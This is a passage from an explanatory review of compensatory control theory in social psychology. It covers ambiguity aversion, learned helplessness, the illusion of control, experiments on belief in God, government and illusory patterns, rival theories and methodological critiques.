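# Compensatory control and the desire for structure under uncertainty

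## Basic ideas of control, uncertainty and ambiguity

In social psychology, compensatory control means making up for a lack of control over one's own life by believing more strongly in some order or controlling power outside oneself, such as a god, a government, a hierarchy or a strong leader. The theory of that name dates from 2008 but draws on older work about helplessness, gambling and prejudice. Economists study the related question of how people bet when they do not know the odds.

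Suppose a 50-year-old welder loses his job when his factory closes. He applies for other jobs and hears nothing. At the next election he is drawn to a candidate who promises to restore order to the country, although the candidate has no particular plan for welders. Such cases are probably not rare. *Do we need a strong captain to navigate the COVID-19 pandemic*, an article on the wish for a strong leader, cites studies that link uncertainty, threat and economic inequality to lower trust in government, weaker support for democracy and a greater appeal of radical leaders. These correlations don't show which aspect of losing a job might explain the welder's response. He has at least four problems, which researchers often fail to distinguish.

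### Four troubles in one

He may have little personal control, which is the belief that his own actions can bring about or prevent the outcomes that matter to him. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) gives an exact definition of control itself, drawn from research on animal learning. It compares the probability of an outcome if the agent acts with its probability if the agent does not. The agent has some control if the two differ for at least one available act, and none otherwise. If the welder's chance of finding work this year is 5 percent whether he writes forty applications or none, he has no control over it. If the applications raise it to 30 percent, he has a good deal. A lack of control need not be a misfortune, since an heir who will be rich whatever she does has no control over her wealth. Personal control is a belief about these two probabilities,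 and the belief can be wrong.

The welder is also uncertain about the world, since he does not know whether the steel trade will recover or whether his town will shrink. This uncertainty is different from a lack of control. A prisoner with a fixed sentence knows his release date but cannot change it. A woman who leaves a salaried job to start a firm may gain influence over her future while becoming less sure what it holds. Lacking information is also different from feeling uncertain, because many people lack information and do not mind. *Fear, Fanaticism, and Fragile Identities* makes this distinction and argues that uncertainty must be felt before it can contribute to fanaticism.

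The welder is also uncertain about who he is, now that he no longer does the work he did for thirty years. The psychologist Michael Hogg built a theory on this kind of uncertainty alone. In *Uncertainty, Group Identification and Intergroup Behavior*, Hogg (2024) argues that people who are unsure of who they are look for groups to belong to, especially groups with sharp boundaries, shared goals and clear rules, because members know what to think and how to behave. He expects people to long for decisive leaders when the uncertainty is extreme and lasting and they feel they lack the means to resolve it. He thinks the same uncertainty can be an exciting challenge for people with adequate means, but concedes that nobody has directly tested how uncertainty and means interact. Hogg's theory can therefore explain the welder's vote without mentioning control. To distinguish it from compensatory control,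 an experimenter would have to lower people's sense of control without changing their sense of who they are, which is difficult.

Suppose a college offers a job seeker a retraining course, and 60 of every 100 past graduates found work. He cannot know whether he will find work, but he has a fair idea of his chances. Economists call this situation risk. If the course is too new to have graduates, he faces ambiguity, which is uncertainty in which the probabilities themselves are unknown.

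### Ellsberg's two urns

The decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg devised the standard test of how people respond to ambiguity. He designed it to challenge the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, which made no distinction between known and unknown odds. Savage had shown in 1954 that anyone whose choices obey a short list of axioms behaves as if they assigned a definite probability to every event, including one-off events.

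Savage's theory builds on the idea, which Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti worked out in the 1920s, that bets reveal probabilities. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, explain it with a game. A bettor names a price for a ticket that pays $100 if some event occurs, and an opponent then decides whether the bettor must buy or sell the ticket at that price. A bettor who thinks the chance is 25 percent should name $25. At a lower price, the opponent can make the bettor sell the ticket for less than the bettor thinks it is worth, and at a higher price, buy it for more. The game works the same way whether the 25 percent comes from a roulette wheel or a hunch.

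Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, asked people to imagine two urns of 100 balls. One holds exactly 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds an unknown mix of the two colours, anywhere from no red balls to 100. The player draws one ball and wins $100 if it is the winning colour. Most of the people he asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, but they preferred to draw from the 50–50 urn whether red or black won.

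No single probability is consistent with both answers. Suppose such a player thinks the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is *r*. If the player prefers the 50–50 urn when red wins, *r* must be below one half. If the player also prefers it when black wins, 1 − *r* must be below one half, so *r* must be above one half. Such a player might offer $40 each for a ticket on red and a ticket on black from the unknown urn, even though the two tickets together are certain to pay $100.

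Ambiguity aversion means preferring a bet with known odds to a comparable bet with unknown odds. Suppose one urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds the two colors in an unknown mix. Someone who picks the 50–50 urn when red wins may only suspect that the other urn has few red balls, in which case they should switch urns when black wins. Choosing the 50–50 urn both times shows ambiguity aversion. Risk aversion differs in that it can appear even when the odds are known, as when someone takes a sure $40 over a draw from the 50–50 urn that is worth more on average.

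Ellsberg never let people choose the colour and the urn together, because they could then toss a coin to pick the colour. Their chance of winning from the urn with the unknown mix would be exactly one half, whatever the mix, so there would be no ambiguity to avoid. The same reasoning is an argument against preferring the urn with the known mix.

He did not think his violators were confused. They included economists and statisticians, some of whom reconsidered their answers in the light of the axioms and kept them, and Savage himself was one. This was an informal poll with imaginary money, good evidence that thoughtful people can hold the preference and poor evidence of how many do. A minority leaned the other way and preferred the unknown urn. On Ellsberg's account, what people lack when they face that urn is confidence in their estimate, because the information behind it is scanty, unreliable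 or in conflict. Many then act, Ellsberg proposed, as if bad outcomes were somewhat likelier than their own best guess. (Maxmin expected utility, a later decision rule, pushes this caution to its limit by judging each option on the worst odds the agent considers possible.)

The player cannot influence which ball is drawn from either urn. Preferring known odds is therefore not the same as wanting control, and whether people who prefer known odds also tend to want control is an empirical question.

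### Where the ideas came from

Ellsberg took the word "ambiguity" from psychology, where it had a looser meaning. Else Frenkel-Brunswik (1908–1958), who co-wrote *The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), described an "intolerance of ambiguity" in papers of 1948 and 1949 (Kranebitter and Reinprecht, 2022, *Authoritarianism, Ambivalence, Ambiguity*). She meant a tendency towards black-and-white answers and early conclusions, often at the expense of the facts, which she traced to insecurity and inner conflict. She applied "ambiguity" to unclear pictures or mixed verdicts rather than to bets. Hampton's *Intolerance of Ambiguity* lists studies linking this intolerance to superstition, stress and caution, and notes that researchers had measured it in many different ways. A 1973 University of Massachusetts thesis, *Intolerance of ambiguity and anxiety*, called the results of attempts to validate the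 concept mixed and contradictory. Part of the idea survives in the need for closure, the wish for any firm answer to a question rather than continued uncertainty.

In an early experiment on control, published in 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave one group of dogs electric shocks that each dog could end by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group was paired with one in the first and received the same shocks at the same times, but could do nothing to stop them. A third group received no shocks. Later, the researchers put the dogs in a box where they could escape a shock by jumping a low barrier. Most dogs in the second group failed to learn this, while those in the other two groups learned it well. Seligman and Maier concluded that the second group had learned that nothing they did mattered, and the phenomenon became known as learned helplessness.

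They have since reversed the explanation. Baratta and colleagues report that prolonged shock produces passivity by itself, through serotonin-releasing cells in the brainstem. Animals instead learn that they have control, which activates circuits at the front of the brain that damp the response. The experimental design has held up better than the first explanation because the shocks were identical, so only control could account for the difference. Baratta and colleagues object to studies that compare uncontrollable stress with no stress, since these cannot separate the effect of lacking control from the effect of the stress itself.

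That objection also applies to experiments on people. Psychologists usually lower personal control with a control threat, such as asking participants to recall an event over which they had no control. Noordewier and Rutjens (2020), in *Personal need for structure shapes the perceived impact of reduced personal control*, did this with 161 participants at Leiden University, who also had to give three reasons why the future is uncontrollable. The instructions deliberately did not ask for an unpleasant event, but participants still rated their lack of control in it at 2.33 on a seven-point scale from unpleasant to pleasant. Unless the comparison group recalls something about as unpleasant, this procedure may change people's mood as well as their sense of control.

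Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, studied the opposite mistake, an expectation of success higher than the odds warrant. Clark and Wohl (2021), in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling*, describe her best-known experiment. Office workers bought a $1 lottery ticket, a card showing a football player. Twenty-seven chose their card and 26 took the one the experimenter handed them. Before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Those who had chosen their card asked for $8.67 on average, while the others asked for $1.96. In another experiment, participants could swap their ticket for one in a lottery with plainly better odds. Of those who had learned their ticket's numbers one at a time over several days, 64 percent kept it, compared with 32 percent of those who had learned them all at once.

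Langer's finding entered the textbooks, though Robert Ladouceur's team in Quebec had trouble reproducing it with coins and dice. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) pointed out that a chooser might like the player on the card or fear regretting the sale of a winner. They ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and found that choosing almost never made people feel more likely to win. In the exceptions, people had picked a box they already thought was more likely to win. The result held when the odds were unknown. When participants knew only that between one and five of six numbers would win, choosers staked 27 cents on average and non-choosers 26. Clark and Wohl accept the result but doubt that it refutes Langer, because real gamblers do hold such beliefs, about birthdays and lucky numbers for example, and choosing lets them act on those beliefs.

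*Changing the World and Changing the Self* (Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder, 1982) is the closest precursor to compensatory control. Rothbaum and colleagues objected to reading passivity and submission as signs that a person has given up on control. In their account, people seek primary control by trying to change the world to suit their wishes. When that fails, they often turn to secondary control and adjust themselves to the world. They may expect little to avoid disappointment, rely on luck as if it were an ability, look for meaning in what has happened, or submit to a powerful leader, group or deity to share in its power. Rothbaum and colleagues accept that some people do give up. But if submission can be an attempt at control, researchers need an independent way to distinguish it from giving up.

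Compensatory control theorists kept the idea that one kind of control can substitute for another. As Noordewier and Rutjens summarise, they explain this substitution by a desire for structure, meaning a world that looks orderly and predictable.

### How to read the numbers

Many of the experiments compare the average scores of two groups. The effect size *d* is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their group's average. In the first experiment by Klusowski and colleagues, 794 people rated their chance of winning a lottery from 1 to 9. People who made a choice averaged 5.49, and those who did not averaged 5.45. The standard deviation was about 1.7, so *d* was 0.02. Its 95 percent interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.12 to 0.16. By convention, psychologists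 call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group about 56 percent of the time when *d* is 0.2 and about 71 percent of the time when it is 0.8, compared with 50 percent by pure chance.

Surveys more often report a correlation, *r*, which runs from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1. When Noordewier and Rutjens had two coders read the participants' stories and guess how each writer felt, the guesses correlated with the writers' own ratings at *r* = 0.54 for pleasantness and *r* = 0.39 for importance. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, here 29 and 15 percent. The scales of *d* and *r* differ, so with two groups of equal size, a *d* of 0.2 corresponds to an *r* of only 0.1.

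A Bayes factor states how many times more likely the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 80 percent of the time. Eight heads in ten tosses are about seven times more likely with the biased coin, so the Bayes factor is about 7 in favour of bias. Five heads are about nine times more likely with the fair coin. A Bayes factor can therefore support the hypothesis of no effect, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find an effect. The Bayes factor also depends on the rival hypothesis. If the biased coin landed heads 55 percent of the time instead, ten tosses would provide almost no evidence either way.

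Researchers preregister a study by publicly recording their hypotheses, sample size and analysis before they see the data. Without this record, they can measure five things, report only the one that worked and sincerely believe they had expected it. Klusowski and colleagues preregistered all 17 experiments and flagged the few measures that were not in the plan.

Preregistration does less to prevent publication bias, the distortion that arises when positive results are published more often than null results. Small studies make this bias worse. With 27 people in one group and 26 in the other, as in Langer's lottery experiment, a difference has to reach a *d* of about 0.55 to pass the usual test of statistical significance. If journals publish only the studies that pass, published experiments of that size will show effects of at least 0.55 even where the true effect is 0.1. With the 794 people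 in the first Klusowski experiment, a *d* of 0.14 would have been enough.

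## Why losing control should make order attractive

In *God and the Government*, Kay, Gaucher, Napier and colleagues (2008) tried to explain why so many people believe in God and why people so often defend the political system they live under. They proposed that belief in either God or the system can make up for a lack of personal control.

The argument for compensatory control starts from the premise that people need to see the world as non-random. They can meet this need by believing in their own control, or in a powerful God or a competent government, because whatever any of these brings about did not happen by chance. Belief in outside order can therefore substitute for belief in personal control, and people who lose personal control should believe more strongly in outside order.

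The premise is unusual in ranking order above control. Rothbaum and colleagues had assumed that people who submit to a powerful leader want control and gain it by sharing in the leader's. Friesen's (2013) thesis, *Seeking Structure in Social Organization*, which Kay co-supervised, instead treats personal control as a subgoal of the wish to see the world as orderly. If that is right, good luck can also be threatening, because an undeserved windfall shows as much as a flood does that large events can happen for no reason. Friesen lists both kinds of event among those that shake people's sense of control.

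Noordewier and Rutjens tested the ranking indirectly. They reasoned that if people want control mainly for the sake of order, those with a greater need for structure should be more troubled by losing control. Leiden students filled in a questionnaire on that need, then recalled an event they could not control. Students who scored one standard deviation higher rated their lack of control 0.44 points more important and 0.32 points more unpleasant, on seven-point scales. Further studies did not show that such people also value being in control more, as the researchers had thought they might. The results fit the theory, though people with a strong need for structure may be more upset by unpleasant events of any kind.

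### A glass kept full from several sources

Kay's team compared the need for order to a glass that is full when a person sees as much order in the world as they want. As Friesen explains the analogy, people fill the glass with personal control as far as they can, then top it up with belief in outside order. Suppose the welder's glass holds ten units, and he used to get seven from control over his own life and three from faith in the state. If losing his job leaves him with four units of personal control, he needs six from outside. Psychologists have no such units, so an experiment can show that belief in outside order rises when personal control falls, but not that it rises by the amount needed to fill the glass.

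The exchange should also work in reverse. In-Mind's article *Sense-making through science* cites experiments in which people whose faith in one outside power had weakened tried to regain personal control or turned to another outside power. *For God (or) country* (Kay, Shepherd, Blatz and colleagues, 2010) calls the relation between religious and political faith hydraulic. According to Kellogg Insight's summary of the work, *Government or God?* (2010), people turn to God when the government looks unstable, and to the government when their faith in God falters.

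Order can compensate for lost control even when no one is in charge. In one study that In-Mind describes, participants chose between two of three accounts of how life arose: intelligent design, in which a designer guides the process; Darwin's theory, which leaves room for chance; and a version of evolution that emphasises order. Threatening participants' sense of control made the orderly version more attractive when the alternative was Darwin's theory, though neither involves a designer. It did not affect the choice between orderly evolution and intelligent design. A controlling agent may therefore be only one source of order among many, which would make the theory broader than its original examples of God and government suggest.

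### Four ways to restore a sense of order

Landau, Kay and Whitson (2015), in *Compensatory control and the appeal of a structured world*, distinguish four strategies people use when they have lost control. One is to bolster their personal agency by reassuring themselves that they can still make things happen, if necessary in another part of life. In one experiment, people prompted to think about disorder formed stronger intentions to protect the environment, and these intentions raised their sense of control. Another strategy is to rely on an external agent they believe acts for them, as the welder does when he votes for a candidate who promises order.

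A more practical strategy is to affirm specific structure, meaning clear links between actions and results in the area where the person lost control. *Structure in transition* (Gibbs, Ortosky and colleagues, 2025) examines soldiers who take civilian jobs. The army gave them a daily routine, a chain of command and a regular path to promotion, and civilian employers rarely offer as much. A veteran who looks for an employer with clear rules and fixed routines is seeking specific structure.

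Landau and colleagues added a fourth strategy to the three that earlier researchers had described. They called it nonspecific structure, meaning simple, clear and consistent interpretations of things that may have nothing to do with the loss of control. The theory's boldest claim is that losing control makes people want even this unrelated structure. For example, a man who has lost his job has practical reasons to want clear hiring rules, but he may also come to prefer a simple account of dementia, which he has no practical reason to want.

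Friesen describes an experiment by Bastiaan Rutjens and colleagues that tested such a case. Participants read two descriptions of a degenerative disease. In one, the patient declined through five fixed stages. In the other, symptoms came in no fixed order, but the outlook was more hopeful. Of the participants whose sense of control had been threatened, 46 percent preferred the staged disease, compared with 18 percent of the others. Most of the threatened participants still chose the more hopeful disease, so other wishes often outweighed the wish for order.

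### Order as comfort and order as a basis for action

Kay and his colleagues have given two explanations for why people need order. One is that randomness makes people anxious and order calms them. Laurin, Kay and Moscovitch (2008), in *On the belief in God*, had 47 people visualise something that provoked anxiety, and for half of them the exercise also lowered their sense of personal control. In that half only, the more anxious participants later believed more strongly in a controlling God. Forty-seven people is a very small sample for comparing the correlation between anxiety and belief across two groups. *Thought-control difficulty motivates structure seeking* extends the idea to control over one's own mind. People who struggled to control their thoughts saw more causal connections between remote events and more non-existent objects in visual noise, and unpleasant arousal accounted for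 the link.

The other, later answer is that order makes action worthwhile. *Who needs control?* (Gibbs, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a review that Kay co-wrote, describes a process in three stages. Losing control undermines a person's belief that the world is orderly. The person restores that belief by any available means. The person then feels in control again and can go back to pursuing goals. The reasoning is that people will make an effort only if they believe that causes have regular effects. Nobody would practise the piano, for example, if they thought practice was unrelated to skill.

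The paper on veterans supports part of this account, but it does not show that losing control makes people seek structure. It cites experiments in which descriptions of regular events, such as the earth's orbit and the tides, made people more willing to work towards their goals. In the paper's own three studies, people who saw more structure in a workplace felt more capable of doing the job and, partly for that reason, felt a stronger sense of belonging there. Only one of the three was an experiment, and it measured how capable people expected to feel.

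Some of the other evidence may have a simpler explanation. In a Canadian study that the 2023 review cites, members of ethnic minorities became more motivated to pursue their long-term goals after reading that their society was becoming fairer. A fairer society is more orderly because effort leads more reliably to reward. But it also gives minorities a better chance of success, which could be enough to explain why they were more motivated.

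If order is a comfort, faith in God can permanently make up for lost control, and a believer may never try to regain personal control. If order is a basis for action, outside order is a means of getting personal control back, and a belief that leaves people passive has failed to do this. Conspiracy theories are hard to explain on the action account, because a world run by hidden enemies is orderly but gives a person little reason to try. The appeal of strict societies is also hard to explain. *The Mutual Constitution of Culture and Psyche* (2023) reports that people who lack personal control prefer "tight" cultures, which have strong norms and little tolerance for breaking them. But tight cultures then lower people's sense of personal control further, while raising their sense of collective control. On the action account, tight cultures therefore worsen the problem that makes people want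 them, unless people are content to act through a group.

### Rival explanations

Other psychologists accept that threatened people cling to beliefs and groups but disagree about what the threat is. Hart (2014) writes that terror management theory, which dates from the mid-1980s, has probably done the most to generate current ideas about psychological defence. According to the theory, people know they will die and keep their fear of death in check with a worldview that gives life order, purpose and permanence (Hart, 2015). Reminding them of death should therefore make them defend that worldview.

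Control theorists suspect that death disturbs people because they cannot control it. A reminder of a death that people choose for themselves should still provoke defensiveness if mortality is the problem, but not if lack of control is. Stollberg, Fritsche and Jonas (2024), in *To change, but not to preserve!*, cite experiments in which thinking about an uncontrolled death strengthened people's attachment to their groups, compared with thinking about a controlled death or about dental pain. That favours the control account, though Fritsche co-authored these experiments and has a rival theory of his own. The effects of death reminders are also in doubt. Czepluch, Jugert and Fritsche (2026), in *Norm vigilance in reaction to control threat*, cite a pooled analysis of 64 studies in which such reminders made people conform more to social norms, but the effect shrank after a correction for publication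 bias and selective analysis.

In Hogg's uncertainty-identity theory, people who are unsure who they are look for a group to belong to. This differs most clearly from compensatory control theory when there is no group to join. An account of dementia as a series of stages offers no group membership, so its appeal after a control threat is hard to explain with Hogg's theory. Conversely, a newly retired executive may have money, health and plenty of control but no longer know who she is. Hogg would expect her to look for a group to join, but compensatory control theory gives no reason to expect this.

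A disturbed sense of identity and low personal control often occur together. In *Sense of Control Requires Sense of Self*, Doyle analysed a nationally representative survey of 4,904 people and found that very few people with a disturbed sense of identity felt highly in control of their lives, whereas some people facing hardship still did. A disturbed sense of identity may therefore be one cause of low personal control. But losing control could also unsettle a person's identity, and surveys of this kind cannot establish which causes which.

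Steven Heine, Travis Proulx and Kathleen Vohs proposed the meaning maintenance model in 2006. They defined meaning as the relations that people expect to hold between things. When something violates an expectation, people feel uneasy, and they can relieve the feeling by affirming another belief that is still intact, even an unrelated one. This closely resembles the search for nonspecific structure, but more kinds of events can trigger it. For example, seeing a playing card with black hearts doesn't reduce anyone's control, but according to the model it might be enough to make people hold more firmly to their moral beliefs.

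Czepluch and colleagues also cite a finding that threats to meaning made people more inclined to see patterns and more accurate at detecting complex ones. The greater accuracy suggests that people were also trying harder to learn how things worked, because merely wanting to see order would lead them to report more patterns whether or not they were real.

Group-based control theory, which Immo Fritsche set out in *Agency Through the We* (2022), holds that people who lack personal control try to regain it by acting as members of a capable group. The welder's union, for example, might be able to reopen the factory even though he cannot. In this theory the group is part of the self, whereas in compensatory control theory people rely on an outside power, such as God or the government. Compensatory control theorists expect people who lack control to resist social change because it makes the world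 less predictable. Fritsche expects them to support change if their group wants it, because making change happen shows most clearly that a group can act.

Stollberg and colleagues tested this prediction on students at German universities. The students wrote down two aspects of their lives that made them feel helpless, or two that made them feel powerful. They then read three proposals about university teaching and research, one of which 82 percent of German students supposedly supported. The researchers presented each proposal either as a change or as a defence of current practice. In the first experiment, with 177 students, the predicted pattern appeared only among those who identified strongly with German students as a group.

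The second experiment, with 178 students, was preregistered. When the group wanted change, students who had written about feeling helpless were more willing to act for their group's proposal than for the others, by 4.51 to 3.89 on a seven-point scale. They showed no such preference when the group wanted to keep things as they were. But they were not reliably more willing to act for their group's change than students who had written about feeling powerful, who averaged 3.94, and this comparison matters most for a theory about losing control. Czepluch and colleagues tested an extension of the theory in five studies and found no convincing evidence that people who lose control pay closer attention to their group's norms or distort them.

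System justification theory, which John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji introduced in 1994, holds that people want to see their social system as legitimate, even when they are near the bottom of it. Kay has also worked on this theory, which often yields the same predictions as compensatory control because the existing system is usually the nearest source of order. The predictions differ when the existing system is disorderly or an orderly alternative is available. Friesen argues that people who want order should like a clear hierarchy whether or not it is the current arrangement. System justification theory predicts instead that people will defend whatever system they have, including a loose and egalitarian workplace.

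### The theory outside the West

In *Who needs control?*, Gibbs and colleagues object that researchers have tested compensatory control almost entirely on Westerners. People in individualistic cultures such as the United States tend to see themselves as separate agents who act on the world, while people in more collectivistic cultures, such as those of East Asia, more often see themselves as parts of families and groups. For them, fitting in with others is a way of exercising control. Someone who never expected to control events alone can lose personal control without concluding that the world is chaotic.

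The most direct evidence comes from two studies by Wang and colleagues (2012). In the first, when their sense of control was threatened, Americans thought a made-up horoscope matched their own personality more closely, while Singaporeans thought it matched less closely. In the second, however, Singaporeans responded to a loss of control by endorsing horoscopes for a close friend. Gibbs and colleagues infer that people in collectivistic cultures may look for order in the lives of those close to them, and may rely on family and friends as well as on God or the government.

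Gibbs and colleagues suspect that restoring order also serves different purposes in different cultures. Churches in the United States name self-control as a primary mission, while churches in Korea name social ties. They therefore expect a restored sense of order to help Americans pursue personal goals and Koreans cooperate with others. They also suggest that a loss of collective control, such as a disaster that leaves a whole community helpless, may disturb people in collectivistic cultures more than a personal setback does.

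Much of their other evidence concerns freedom of choice. For example, European Americans were less likely than Asian Americans to use a discount they had won on a scratch card, partly because they saw it as a shop's attempt to influence them. People can resent such pressure without thinking that the world is random. The revised theory also doesn't easily explain the Singaporean horoscope result. If losing control merely troubles Singaporeans less, their belief should have risen less than the Americans' or stayed the same, but it fell. Gibbs and colleagues call for more experiments that lower personal control in several cultures. Until researchers run them, the critique is more useful as a warning about the existing evidence than as a replacement theory.

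### Whether anything could refute the theory

Compensatory control theory is hard to prove wrong because it allows a loss of control to either strengthen or weaken belief in a horoscope, depending on the country. The long list of proposed substitutes for control makes it even harder. Researchers have counted belief in gods, governments, enemies, stereotypes, scientific progress and objective morality as compensatory, along with a preference for dealing with other people on market terms. *Self-Control, Openness, Personal Need for Structure and Compensatory Control Change* adds hoarding, including stockpiling food and toiletries during the pandemic.

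Some items could fit under more than one of Landau's headings. *Loss of Control Increases Belief in Precognition* treats belief in foreknowledge as a way to make up for lost control. That belief could be confidence in one's own powers (personal agency) or a belief that the future is already settled (structure).

The substitution claim also makes the theory hard to refute with null results. If people who have lost control do not believe more strongly in God, a defender can reply that they compensated by trusting the government more or by tidying their desks, and no experimenter can measure every possible substitute.

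Defenders can answer much of this criticism by establishing what people regard as orderly before testing what they prefer. Friesen's participants first rated hierarchical groups as more orderly than equal ones. In later experiments, threatening participants' sense of control made hierarchy more attractive, but made it less attractive when Friesen described the hierarchy as unstructured. The theory would give no reason to expect that reversal if anything could count as structure. In-Mind reports a similar check on theories that divide a process into stages, such as the five stages of grief. A control threat made these theories more popular, although participants judged them more orderly but less credible than theories of gradual change, so credibility is unlikely to explain the effect.

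Committing to a prediction in advance also helps. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues, including Kay, did this in a registered replication that tested the link between lost control and religious belief in two countries.

Critics can therefore refute the theory's particular predictions, even if no single experiment could refute the whole. The most damaging result would be a large experiment in which the control threat worked, and participants saw the belief on offer as orderly and had no other obvious way to restore order, yet their belief did not change. One such failure with belief in God would count mainly against the claim about God, but repeated failures with gods, governments, hierarchies and patterns would count against the idea that people need order at all, since it is implausible that they always restore it through the one thing the experimenters did not measure.

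## Experiments on belief in gods, governments and patterns

The first direct evidence for compensatory control came from small laboratory experiments, most of them published between 2008 and 2013. Large replications later failed to reproduce some of the best-known results, so the findings remain unsettled. The designs are still useful because several of them distinguish a desire for order from low mood, a desire for comfort or wishful thinking, which surveys can rarely do.

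### A God who controls and a God who created

In the first study of *God and the Government*, Kay and colleagues asked half the participants to write about a good event they had brought about themselves, and the other half about a good event they had no control over. Some participants then rated their belief in a God who controls what happens in the world, and others rated their belief in a God who created it. Those who had recalled an uncontrolled event believed more strongly in the controlling God than those who had recalled a controlled one. Belief in the creator showed no such difference.

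Kay's team had good reason to ask for pleasant events, because if both groups write about something good, their moods should be closer. Gloomy people may turn to religion for reasons unrelated to order. When Noordewier and Rutjens let students choose the event, the students mostly wrote about communication with other people, travel, studies and health, and found the memories unpleasant.

The creator questions address another possible explanation, that religion may comfort shaken people by offering love, company and a life after death. Someone who wants any of these should believe more strongly in God under either description. Compensatory control theory predicts stronger belief only in the God who controls events, because a God who made the world and then left it alone does not prevent random events. Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues (2019) interpret the contrast the same way in *Compensatory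 control and religious beliefs*.

Gratitude could also explain the result. A student who writes about an unexpected scholarship may want to thank God for it, which implies a God who intervenes. The creator questions do not rule this out. The study also compared a threat to control with a boost to control and had no neutral group, so it is impossible to tell whether recalling good luck raised belief in God or recalling one's own success lowered it.

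The bigger problem is that the key comparison had only about nine people per group. In a simple comparison of two groups that small, a difference must reach a *d* of about 1.0 to be statistically significant, which is above the usual threshold for a large effect in psychology. Kay's team adjusted for how religious each person was, which removes some of the variation between people and somewhat reduces the difference needed. But Hoogeveen and colleagues calculate that the study had only a 12 to 17 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size later suggested by pooled analyses. The null result for the creator is equally uncertain, because a comparison this small could easily miss a moderate effect. Hoogeveen and colleagues also computed Bayes factors for this study and Kay's early follow-ups and found that each provided only weak to moderate evidence, although the 2008 paper had been cited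 602 times by September 2018.

The paper also contains a second experiment on God, which again found stronger belief after a control threat and linked the effect to people's defensiveness about randomness. A further experiment moved from religion to politics. Participants whose sense of control the researchers had lowered defended their social and political system more strongly. (The paper's third study was a survey of 67 countries.)

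In the last experiment, the researchers instead challenged the usefulness of outside systems of control, and participants responded by claiming more control over their own lives than they actually had. This result is harder to explain by mood or comfort. Unhappy people may cling to a church or a state, but it isn't obvious why doubts about the state should make them overrate their own influence. Deciding to rely on oneself because the government is unreliable would not require any illusion. Of the paper's experiments, this one therefore bears most directly on the claim that personal control and outside order can replace each other.

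### Images in empty pictures

Whitson and Galinsky (2008), in *Lacking Control Increases Illusory Pattern Perception*, extended the idea beyond gods and governments by proposing that people who lack control find meaningful connections in things that are random or unrelated. Earlier research had hinted at this. Trobriand islanders who fished in the deep sea, where storms come suddenly, had far more fishing rituals than those who fished in shallow water. Parachutists were more likely to see a non-existent figure in a noisy picture just before a jump than at an earlier time. But deep-sea fishing is also dangerous, and parachutists about to jump are probably frightened, so Whitson and Galinsky ran six experiments to test whether a lack of control was enough to produce the effect.

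| Participants | How the researchers lowered control | What they measured | Low control | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | Random feedback on a task | Score on a need-for-structure questionnaire | 44.9 | 38.2 |
| 36 | Random feedback on a task | Images "seen" in 12 empty pictures | 5.16 | 3.47 |
| 41 | Recalling an event without control | Perceived link between a superstitious act and a later event | 4.92 | 3.50 |
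| 25 | Recalling a threatening event without control | Images "seen" in 10 pictures of random dots | 2.92 | 0.92 |
| 44 | News of a volatile stock market | Bad reports remembered about a company that had four | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 50 | Recalling an event without control | Images "seen" in 12 empty pictures | 5.44 | 3.47 with no recall; 3.24 with recall and self-affirmation |

The second experiment is the best known. Participants first tried to identify a concept. One group received random feedback that was unrelated to their answers, and the other received none. Both groups then looked at 24 grainy pictures. Half contained a hard-to-see object, and the researchers had used software to remove every trace of an object from the rest. Participants had to say whether each picture contained an object and, if so, what it was. Those who had received random feedback reported seeing one in 43 percent of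 the empty pictures, compared with 29 percent in the other group.

This famous difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Its *p*-value was 0.09, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 9 times in 100 if the feedback had no effect. Psychologists normally require fewer than 5 in 100. Both groups also found nearly all the real images, 11.4 out of 12 on average, so these images were too easy to show whether people without control also become better at spotting real patterns. The experiment also could not distinguish a stronger wish to find order from a greater readiness to guess.

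The comparison group is a weakness too. Seligman and Maier gave their paired dogs identical shocks, but here only one group received feedback, so only that group had the frustration of seeming to get things wrong for no reason. Whitson and Galinsky found in a pretest with 28 people that the feedback did not lower self-esteem, but it could still have annoyed or confused participants.

The fourth experiment dealt with fear more directly. Everyone recalled a threatening situation, but half chose one in which they had control and half one in which they did not. Those who recalled lacking control saw more images in random dots and thought it more likely that people in ambiguous stories were conspiring (4.42 versus 3.50). Two raters who did not know which group each writer belonged to found no reliable difference in how threatening the situations had felt, but with only 25 stories they could have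 missed a moderate one. Ratings of threat also might not capture differences in how the situations ended. A driver who had control of a skidding car probably remembers a narrow escape, while one who had no control may remember a crash.

Whitson and Galinsky included conspiracies to test another explanation, that people without control simply think less carefully. Believing in a conspiracy takes some mental effort, because one has to fit many people's actions into a single plan. It also offers little comfort, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation. In an additional experiment with 86 participants, reported only in a note, the effect was about as large when the story concerned someone else as when it concerned the reader, which makes it less likely that people merely felt persecuted.

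The superstition experiment used stories, such as one in which a person knocks on wood before an important meeting and then has an idea approved. Participants who had recalled a lack of control saw a closer link between the two events and worried more about performing such acts in future. The other participants had recalled being in control, as in Kay's first study, so the experiment had no neutral group.

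The stock-market experiment is the least convincing as a test of personal control. Participants first read that the market was either volatile, under the headline "Rough Seas Ahead for Investors", or stable. They then read 16 good and 8 bad reports about company A, and 8 good and 4 bad about company B. The proportion of bad news was the same for both companies, but people often link the rarer kind of news with the company they know less about. In the stable market, participants remembered the number of bad reports about B almost exactly. In the volatile market, they remembered one too many, and only 25 percent chose to invest in B, compared with 58 percent in the stable market.

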